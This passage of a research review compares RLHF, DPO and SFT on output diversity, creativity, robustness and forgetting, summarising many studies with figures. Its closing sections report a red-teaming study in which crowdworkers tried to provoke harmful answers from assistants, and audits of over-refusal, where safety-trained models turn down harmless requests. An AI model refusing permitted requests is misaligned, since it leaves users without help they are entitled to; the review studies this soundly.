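The basic method somewhat lowered quality as scored by an automated judge, though less in larger models. Asking the model to reason first avoided this drop and improved quality in the larger models. Users can also ask for answers whose probability is below a chosen threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied results. The main drawback is that the model has to write several answers.

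After DPO, the Tülu model's diversity was about 30% with verbalized sampling, nearly three times its diversity with ordinary requests and two-thirds of the base model's. Post-training had made varied poems less likely, but the model could still write many of them.

### Four ways to train for variety

Changing the training makes the variety of outputs depend less on how the user words a request. Slocum et al., Lanchantin et al. and Sun et al. each propose a method for this, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) adds a fourth, called MoDA. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their gains can't be compared across rows.

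| Method | What it changes | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft preference learning | Sets separate weights for variety and for closeness to the starting model | Better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature changes, on all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures | Falls at high settings, but the text mostly stays readable |
| Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) | Chooses training pairs by rarity as well as reward | 54.1% of details in invented characters were distinct, against 8.5% with DPO | Reward-model score of 0.141, against 0.139 |
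| Curiosity-driven RLHF | Adds a bonus for unfamiliar text | Distinct word sequences of 0.284 in summaries, against 0.213 with RLHF and 0.404 with SFT | Reward-model score of 0.95, against 0.90 with RLHF |
| MoDA | Rewards the model for answering differently in different numbered roles | Semantic diversity of 0.419, against 0.164 for the starting model and 0.271 with DivPO | Average accuracy of 73.2% on seven tests, against 62.9% and 66.2% |

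**Soft preference learning.** Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities, with cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the starting model found unlikely. They give each its own weight:

expected reward + λ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Setting λ equal to β gives the usual objective. With λ at 1, a model that initially gave A and B equal probability would reproduce the 60–40 split between them, even with β at 0.1. In practice, the method worked best with λ between β and 1, because quality fell when λ was too high.

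Raising λ is like raising the temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so one odd token can derail the rest of the text. When asked for short stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced gibberish, while soft preference learning gave varied stories with far fewer errors.

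The extra variety also helped with difficult mathematics. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, soft preference learning did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature. On easier problems, ordinary DPO did best, which makes sense because trying many approaches is wasteful when the most likely one works.

Diverse preference optimization (Lanchantin et al.) keeps DPO's loss but changes which pairs of answers the model trains on. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer is the rarest of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the most common of the low-scoring ones. Standard practice pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

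The large gain in the table comes from a task that suits the method. The model had to invent a first name, birthplace and occupation, and any correctly formatted answer counted as equally good. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time.

The gain was smaller for full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues had the trained models suggest five keywords for each title, then had the original Llama model write stories from them. At a middle setting, stories from DivPO's keywords had about 15% more distinct words than stories from DPO's, and their reward-model scores were about 2% lower. At the most diverse setting, they had 30% more distinct words and scored about 7% lower.

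**Curiosity-driven RLHF**, proposed by Sun and colleagues, keeps the reward model and PPO but adds a second reward. A small network predicts the language model's internal state after the next token. A large prediction error suggests unfamiliar text and adds a bonus, unless the token was already the model's most likely choice. As the network learns, the bonus for familiar text shrinks, so the language model has to keep producing new continuations to get the same bonus.

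Sun and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. In all four, as in Kirk and colleagues' study, RLHF reduced the variety among summaries of the same post. The bonus recovered 8% to 51% of the lost variety in wording, but only 6% to 18% of the lost variety in meaning. Reward-model scores stayed the same or rose, though the team used the same reward model for training and evaluation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their models' outputs are still generally less varied than those of SFT models.

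During training, MoDA adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt and collects answers from six numbered roles. Each answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores its quality above a threshold based on the starting model's own answers. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model, Qwen3-8B.

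*Forty Shades of Blue* compares MoDA with simpler versions, which helps explain the result. Giving the starting model the role instructions without training produced much less variety than MoDA. Training with the roles but rewarding only quality produced even less. Rewarding only diversity gave the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

MoDA's results also have weak points. The main diversity measure closely resembles the bonus the model learned to maximise. On a separate measure, based on whether one answer implies another, the increase was much smaller, from 0.427 to 0.482. MoDA's proposals for future research papers were only slightly more varied than the starting model's and less varied than DivPO's. When the model reasoned before answering, diversity rose much further, but its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

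### Is the loss inherent?

The evidence suggests that much of the narrowing comes from the usual objective and how developers choose training pairs, and that models can learn from preferences without their outputs narrowing. In the character-writing task, DPO and DivPO started from the same model and used the same loss, but DPO greatly reduced variety while DivPO greatly increased it. MoDA's outputs became more varied when its reward included diversity and less varied when it didn't.

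These gains are less complete than they look. DivPO and MoDA started with chat models that had already been post-trained, so the improved models may still be less varied than a base model. Curiosity-driven RLHF, which stays closest to standard RLHF, recovered only part of the variety that RLHF removed.

Some trade-off is also unavoidable when one answer is better than the others, because giving the others more often lowers average quality. When many answers are equally good, greater variety need not lower quality. The right amount of variety therefore depends on the request, and MoDA allows for this. With the role instruction, the model gives a range of answers. Without it, the model answers as usual, which suits a question such as when Einstein was born.

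## Are RLHF models more creative?

Models with preference training are usually more creative than base models if creativity means producing a range of good outputs. They are less creative if it means originality alone, or variety regardless of quality. They differ much less from SFT models, and few studies separate the effects of RLHF from those of the rest of post-training.

### Novelty, quality and range

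Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty combined with quality. By this definition, a random string of letters is not creative because it is worthless, though new. A birthday poem made of stock phrases may please its reader, but it is not creative either because it isn't new. Many studies of language models measure only novelty or variety, so their results are easy to misread.

It also matters whether researchers judge one output or many. Someone who asks for a single bedtime story cares about that story. If 30 pupils ask the same model for a story on the same theme, their teacher will also notice how much the stories differ. The two judgments can conflict, as they do for Karouzos and colleagues' trained models, which wrote better stories than the base model but far fewer kinds.

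### A hundred imaginary customers

Mohammadi's *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) disputes the claim that RLHF models are more creative. It compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and defines creativity as variety in wording and meaning. Each model generated 100 fictional customers and wrote each one's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

| Feature | Base model | Chat model |
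|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | A wide range | American, Chinese and a few Mexican |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35, most often 32 |
| Myers–Briggs personality types | All 16 | 6 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
| Tone of reviews | Very negative to very positive | Almost all very positive |
| Average review length | 109 characters | 457 characters |

Each model also continued the phrase "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's descriptions of Hopper, a computing pioneer, fell into four groups. Their average similarity in wording was 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the base model's.

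This is good evidence that the chat model is less varied, but nobody rated the quality of the outputs, and some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. In one of its biographies, Hopper graduates from the "University of New York" and takes a master's degree at Columbia, but she actually studied at Vassar and Yale. The chat model made mistakes too, such as giving her two different birthdays. Similarly, a customer under the age of 10 makes a survey about coffee machines more varied but not more useful. Still, a company could learn little from simulated customers who are nearly all women of about 32 and love the product, so some of the variety the chat model lost was useful.

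Mohammadi attributes the loss to RLHF, but the chat model had also been through SFT, which may account for much of it.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. It compares models trained with human or AI feedback with instruction-tuned counterparts without this training. Each model simulated a population of people, and the researchers related the variation within each simulated person to the variation across the population. This helps to distinguish real differences of outlook from randomness. If ten people each pick a colour at random every time someone asks, their answers vary even though their outlooks don't differ. In two areas with good human data, the models trained on feedback were generally less diverse than their counterparts, and no model matched human diversity. The study concerns how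 models represent concepts, so it bears on the range of ideas available to them more than on the quality of their writing.

### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested whether post-training makes models too predictable, because original work is by definition hard to predict. They compared the Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's Instruct versions and with Tülu 3 after each of its three stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR.

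When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the trained models strongly favoured 7. When asked for ten numbers in a row, they spread their choices more evenly, but largely by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats, yet this was the most common result for every trained model. The base models' sequences most often contained three repeats, as random ones do.

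The models then played two games against a program that could see the probabilities of their next moves and chose the best reply. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the models with 70 billion parameters.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
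| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT accounts for about half of Tülu 3's total loss in hide and seek and a third in rock paper scissors. DPO accounts for nearly all the rest. Studies of output diversity found the same pattern.

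The paper's poetry contests bear more directly on creativity than picking an unexpected hiding place does. Llama 3.1 Instruct, the finished Tülu 3 and the base model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, West and Potts took five poems from each model and had people compare them in pairs. They used separate sets of comparisons to find the most original poem, the most pleasant one and the one people preferred.

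| Model | Contests won for originality | For pleasantness | For preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine, receptors and neurotransmitters that "go insane", while Tülu 3's poem describes a rich aroma at dawn and calls coffee "a soothing friend".

People's preferences were almost unrelated to originality (a rank correlation of −0.08) and modestly related to pleasantness (0.34). If the preferences used in training follow the same pattern, RLHF rewards pleasantness somewhat and originality very little.

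Although the contests were small, luck is an unlikely explanation for the base model winning all four on originality. If the three models were equally original, that would happen only once in 81 times. But each contest recognised only the best of 15 poems, which favours a model whose poems vary widely, because it is more likely to produce the most original poem as well as the worst. The base model's poems did have the worst median rank for preference, at 10.5 out of 15.

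The result is mixed under the usual definition of creativity, because the base model won on novelty while the trained models generally did better on quality. The contests also didn't include the SFT version of Tülu 3, so they can't show whether preference training made the poems less original than SFT alone would have.

### Is time always a river?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that when one model repeats itself, switching to another may not give users many fresh ideas. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, 58% of which asked for creative content. They then had 25 models each answer 100 such requests 50 times.

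When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Similarity was measured using embeddings, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, both wrote phrases beginning "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

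In the paper's best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, their answers formed two main groups, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenge several of these findings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. About 80% of answers used a river. The rest used dozens of other images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. In answers from 43 models that Jiang's team had shared, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, so the second group was very small. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

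Their more important objection is that an embedding model can give two answers a high similarity score even when their ideas differ, because answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In Jiang's data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

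It is hard to say how bad this is because neither study included a human comparison. If 50 people wrote a metaphor about time, many would probably choose a river too. Neither study compared base models with models trained with RLHF either, so the results show a problem with current models but not that RLHF caused it. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and synthetic data as possible explanations.

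They also had 25 people judge each of a set of answers, and found that reward models, which are used in RLHF, matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. That could put unusual writing at a disadvantage. The base model's poems in West and Potts's contests were of this kind, since they usually ranked low but won one of the four contests for preference.

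### Several ideas in one answer

Comparing whole answers can also hide variety within them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that aligned models combine ideas in one reply that base models spread over several. If a base model suggests a museum in one answer, a park in another and a boat trip in a third, an aligned model may suggest all three every time. Its answers would look nearly identical, but each user would get more ideas.

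For example, of the 750 answers about time metaphors that Schaeffer's team collected, 132 listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Of the 37 different metaphors in the full set, 26 appeared only in these lists. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river.

This defence works well for brainstorming and requests for information. It is much weaker for stories, because a user who wants one story can't benefit from five plots packed into it.

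### Counting only the good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure that comes closer to the usual definition of creativity. They count variety only among outputs of acceptable quality, and call the result effective semantic diversity. For computer programs, it is

effective diversity = number of different working programs / number of programs sampled

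The researchers wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify a function's input, such as a list of sets of four numbers, and leave the calculation up to the model. A program counts as working if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input. Two programs count as the same if all their results match, even if their code differs.

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, eight of which work, each doing something different. Its score is 8/32, or 25%. If a trained model also writes 32 programs, and 24 work but do only 12 different things, its score is 12/32, or 37.5%. Half of the trained model's working programs are repeats, but it still gives the user more to choose from.

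In the experiment, all kinds of post-training raised effective diversity above the base model's. Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT models because they wrote more programs that worked, even though a greater share of those programs were duplicates.

The advantage over SFT was clear for models whose training ended with reinforcement learning, but not for those that stopped at DPO. This supports RLHF less than it seems to, because Shypula and colleagues avoided pairing Tülu models with Meta's. Their comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning therefore rests on Tülu 3 models, whose reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards (RLVR) rather than human feedback. The quality bar was also low. A function that adds four numbers and one that multiplies them both pass and count as two different ideas. Such variety may be useful for generating training data, but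 it involves little creativity.

Stories have no test inputs, so GPT-4.1 mini rated their quality and similarity from 0 to 1. Each pair of stories then scored

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

The measure can give almost the same score to two polished but similar stories as to two rougher but more different ones. Polished stories with quality ratings of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 would score 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24. Rougher stories with ratings of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.4 would score 0.6 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.22.

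The paper concludes that preference-tuned models also have greater effective diversity in creative writing, but its raw scores for writing tasks don't clearly support this. The table gives these scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three prompt wordings.

| Base model | No further training | Tülu, SFT | Tülu, DPO | Tülu, RLVR | Meta's own chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.8 | 12.3 | 13.4 | – | 3.4 |
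| Llama 2 70B | 7.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | – | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 7.5 |

For the Tülu models, SFT produced nearly all the improvement over the base model. Later training barely changed the score because gains in quality roughly offset losses in variety. With a plain request, for example, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's quality score rose from 68 after SFT to 92 after all its training, while its unadjusted diversity fell from 57 to 21.

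Meta's chat models scored below their own base models in all four rows. The two Llama 2 chat models are the only ones in the study that went through RLHF in the strict sense. These results aren't enough to blame RLHF, because the quality scores look odd. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69 with a plain request but only 36 when the prompt began with two examples, while the finished Tülu 3 model of the same size scored about 90 both ways. The prompts with examples may have suited Meta's models badly.

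In smaller tests, with ten prompts each, preference-tuned models had a moderate advantage over SFT models in both stories and argumentative essays. In brainstorming, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

The result also depends on how one weighs quality against variety, and multiplying the two scores is only one way to do that. Someone who has to use every output will care a great deal about average quality, while an editor who can discard 95 of 100 drafts will care more about how different the good ones are. Among working programs, those from the SFT models were more varied.

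### Writing with a model's help

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT or alone. Shypula and colleagues report that the essays written with InstructGPT, the RLHF-trained model, were less diverse than those written with GPT-3, the base model. The writers' freedom to reject or rewrite suggestions therefore didn't fully make up for the difference between the models.

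As with Llama 2, the two models differ in SFT as well as RLHF. Less variety across a group of essays also doesn't mean any one essay is worse. A student may get a better essay by accepting InstructGPT's suggestions, and the similarity is noticeable only to someone who reads the whole group.

### Training for creativity

Ordinary RLHF rewards originality only if the people comparing answers favour it, and in the poetry contests they didn't. Developers can also reward it directly. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds signals for novelty, diversity and surprise to preference training, alongside quality. *CreativeInstruct* (August 2026) also trains models to be more creative, but with supervised data. So the choice between preferences and fixed examples may matter less than whether the training data or the reward favours original work.

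## Are RLHF models more robust to unfamiliar and hostile inputs?

A robust model answers well when a request differs from those in its training, and it behaves as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. On unfamiliar inputs, RLHF has beaten SFT in some tests and lost in others, and SFT often does as well as RLHF when its training data is better. On hostile inputs, RLHF made early models less harmful, but there is little evidence that it does this better than SFT on good safety data. Both methods can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

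### From Reddit to the news, and from engineers to cooks

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF gave better answers than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, though in most tests its quality fell about as much as SFT's. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran similar tests on newer models, starting from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. For summarisation, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. For advice, they trained them on a forum for engineers and tested them on one about cooking. A small GPT-5 model compared each output with a human-written reference.

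| Training, on the original kind of text only | News summaries, Llama | News summaries, Olmo | Cooking answers, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 39.1% | 57.3% |
| SFT | 36.1% | 39.0% | 64.4% |
| SFT, then RLHF with GRPO | 58.8% | 42.8% | 58.3% |

On news, RLHF beat SFT by a large margin with Llama and a small one with Olmo, but it did worse than SFT on cooking questions. Olmo's results on both tasks were nearly the same with PPO as with GRPO. The Llama result agrees with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that RLHF on Reddit posts transferred well to news, but the Olmo results suggest that how well RLHF transfers depends on the model and the task.

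Training data mattered at least as much as the method. When Karouzos and colleagues mixed ordinary news summaries into Llama's SFT data, the SFT model's win rate on news rose from 36.1% to 57.3%, almost level with the RLHF model that had trained only on Reddit. SFT on news summaries written by a larger model raised it to 83.4%, the best result of any method. However, training on the synthetic data also made the outputs much less varied. Developers who know what kind of text to expect may therefore gain more from collecting examples of it than from switching to RLHF.

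### When the rules of a game change

Much of the recent debate concerns reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, so it bears on RLHF only by analogy. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) started this debate with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which they trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

In the first task, a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king were each worth 10. In the test they were worth 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these new values. For example, a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3 make 24 under the old rule as 10 + 6 + 5 + 3. Under the new rule that sum is 27, but (13 − 5) × (6 − 3) equals 24.

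In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Other tests changed what the model saw, using red cards instead of black ones and routes in cities around the world instead of in New York.

| Task | Change | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
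| Card game, text | New card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | New card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | Relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | Relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game, images | Red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, images | Other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The figures for relative directions are the share of individual steps that were correct. Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from the same model.

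Reinforcement learning improved every result, while SFT worsened every one. But with new card values, reinforcement learning gained only about 3 points, so the difference there comes more from SFT's losses. Those losses are also suspiciously large. A model whose accuracy falls from 81% to 1% may still find the right route but write "north" when the prompt calls for "left".

The shared starting model had already been through some SFT, which reinforcement learning needed. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the outputs were too long and disorganised to score. Reinforcement learning also failed to rescue a model that had been through too much SFT. The gain from reinforcement learning depended on the number of attempts as well. A checking program reported what was wrong with each answer, and the model could then try again.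 Reinforcement learning raised success under the new card values by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one.

### What better supervised data can do

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* tested why SFT failed, using the same card game and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt gave the face cards a new value, but the researchers graded the answers by the old rule. The SFT model succeeded 68% of the time, almost as often as in the ordinary game. It could still play, but it ignored the sentence about card values, which had been the same throughout training.

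The researchers then improved the SFT data in two ways. They varied the face cards' values between examples, and they added written-out reasoning.

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT with varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
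| SFT with both | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

With varied rules, the model learned to read the prompt, but it barely improved on values of 11 to 13, the test Chu and colleagues had used. Most of the improvement on that test came from reasoning examples. With both changes, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on everything except the five-card game.

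This undermines the idea that SFT can only memorise, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained on the same game with reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly copying what reinforcement learning had found. Varied rules might also have improved reinforcement learning, but the comparison didn't test this.

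Some SFT runs may have been too short. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long worked solutions to mathematics problems and tracked its other skills. Many of these declined at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's level. The base model scored 44.1% on graduate-level science questions. One pass through 20,000 solutions raised this to 46.8%, while eight passes through 2,500 solutions, with the same number of training steps, raised it to 59.9%. SFT on a dataset of poorer solutions lowered the score to 38.4%.

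In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to another imbalance. Reinforcement learning usually samples several answers to each problem (eight in their experiments), while SFT often learns from one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per problem scored below that.

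Hou and colleagues then used SFT to train a model on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, and it performed almost as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong results made the two perform equally well. They suggest that many of the wrong answers still contained useful steps. Larger sets of answers also included more of the rarer ways of solving a problem, and models trained on them used those methods more often on unfamiliar tasks.

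SFT on the best mixture generalised better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. When Hou and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on the best mixture scored 42.6, about the same as reinforcement learning at 42.5. SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B alone scored 39.7. These results support SFT as a way to transfer what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, more than as a replacement for reinforcement learning.

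The scoring may also exaggerate how badly SFT generalises. In the experiments with one answer per problem, the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing gets about 10%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't find the model's answers. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, so this test accounts for nearly 4 points of reinforcement learning's lead in the twelve-test average.

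Reinforcement learning also selects its own training data to some extent. GRPO compares several answers to each problem, so the model learns nothing from problems where all the answers are right or all are wrong, which leaves those of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap in generalization.

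### Keeping old skills

Learning a new task can also damage what a model could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and tested it on unrelated skills such as common sense and coding. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning barely affected the old skills, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty.

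Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds solutions close to the starting model. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20%, and otherwise gets it wrong. Removing the wrong answers without changing the balance between A and B gives 75% A and 25% B. The KL divergence from the starting model is then log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If every SFT reference uses method B, the model moves towards 100% B, where it is also always right but has a much larger divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

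Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning reaches the closest solution that is always correct. Real training may not keep the balance between methods, since Sinha and colleagues showed that it tends to favour the more common one. But even a model that used only method A would have a divergence of 0.51, well below 1.61.

KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Both figures use the divergence with the two models swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly better in the small network.

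The researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions to find out which part of reinforcement learning preserves old skills. Two methods trained the model on its own answers and two on answers prepared in advance. One method of each kind also used wrong answers. Only the source of the answers had much effect on forgetting, and even a model trained solely on its own correct answers forgot little. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved old skills as well as reinforcement learning itself, which fits the results on generalisation.

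Other studies also find that SFT usually causes more forgetting, but they disagree about why. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skill even though its KL divergence was larger than the SFT model's, so divergence can't be the whole explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) instead attributes the difference to reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate on particular groups of good answers.

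The effects of SFT also depend on which model wrote the training answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On a set of unfamiliar science questions, the smaller Qwen model beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, usually with a KL penalty, so it may share this advantage. But a learned reward can favour the wrong answers, and a model trained to maximise it may lose useful skills. InstructGPT's scores on public benchmarks fell somewhat during RLHF.

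### Learning the wrong cue

A model may also fail on unfamiliar inputs because it learned a shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a learned reward, which makes its experiment closer to RLHF than those with checkable rewards.

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained with PPO. In one task, each prompt began with a film rating, and the model had to write positive text if the rating was above 6 out of 10 and negative text otherwise. The reward came from a classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative. In some training runs, the word "review" appeared whenever the rating was high and never when it was low, so the model could earn a full reward by following either the rating or the word.

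Test prompts then separated the two cues. Across several such tasks, the models tended to rely on whichever cue was easier to detect using what GPT-2 had learned in pretraining, even when it was the wrong one. Training prompts that contained only the misleading cue helped correct this. They had to make up about 5% of the data in the film-rating task, but half of it when the correct cue was the number of spaces in the text.

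A 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues had found the same bias in SFT. Cruz and colleagues did not train SFT models alongside their own, and they left out runs that failed to learn the task. Still, their results give no reason to think reinforcement learning protects a model from shortcuts. As with SFT, the remedy was more varied training data.

### Trying to provoke harmful answers

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe an early large test at Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from four kinds of assistant:

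- a plain language model, with one sample conversation in its prompt;
- the same model, with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- best-of-N sampling from the prompted model, with a reward model picking the least harmful of 16 answers;
- an RLHF model, which started from the prompted model and trained on the same reward model.

Each came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The crowdworkers didn't know which assistant they were talking to. At every turn they saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers also used the reward model to score the most harmful answer in each conversation.

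The RLHF assistants became less harmful as they grew, according to the reward model's scores, while the other three kinds showed no trend. At the largest size, RLHF matched best-of-16. The crowdworkers' ratings, however, showed no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant, and by those ratings best-of-16 was the hardest to provoke at every size. Adding sample conversations to the prompt made little difference on either measure.

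The trend with size is therefore less certain than it looks, because it appeared only on the score that RLHF had trained the model to raise, and such scores can keep rising after real quality has stopped improving. But the crowdworkers' ratings were noisy too. When other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, agreement on how successful each attempt was reached only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

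Ganguli and colleagues did not test a model trained by SFT on safe answers. Their results are evidence that training on preferences about harm can make a model safer than prompting does, at least by the reward model's scores, but they don't show whether RLHF does this better than SFT. The models they tested are also far weaker than current ones, and both sides have since changed their methods.

### Refusing too much

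The best-of-16 assistants were hard to provoke partly because they gave evasive answers, which can make a model very safe but not very useful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, notes that stronger safety training can lead to over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For instance, the word "kill" might lead a model to refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

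With SFT, developers can adjust this balance directly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the usual loss, which can be written as

loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless requests)

With α at 0.5, the two parts count equally. With α at 0.9, refusals count nine times as much, and the model is more likely to refuse when it shouldn't. Over-refusal therefore depends on choices within a method as well as on the method itself.

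SFT and preference training may have different strengths. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model for businesses, found that SFT was more efficient at making the model safe, while preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal, at both 8 and 111 billion parameters. Cohere therefore used both in the same stage of training, with SFT to strengthen safety and preference pairs to strengthen helpfulness. The preference training was offline, like DPO, so the finding may not apply to RLHF.

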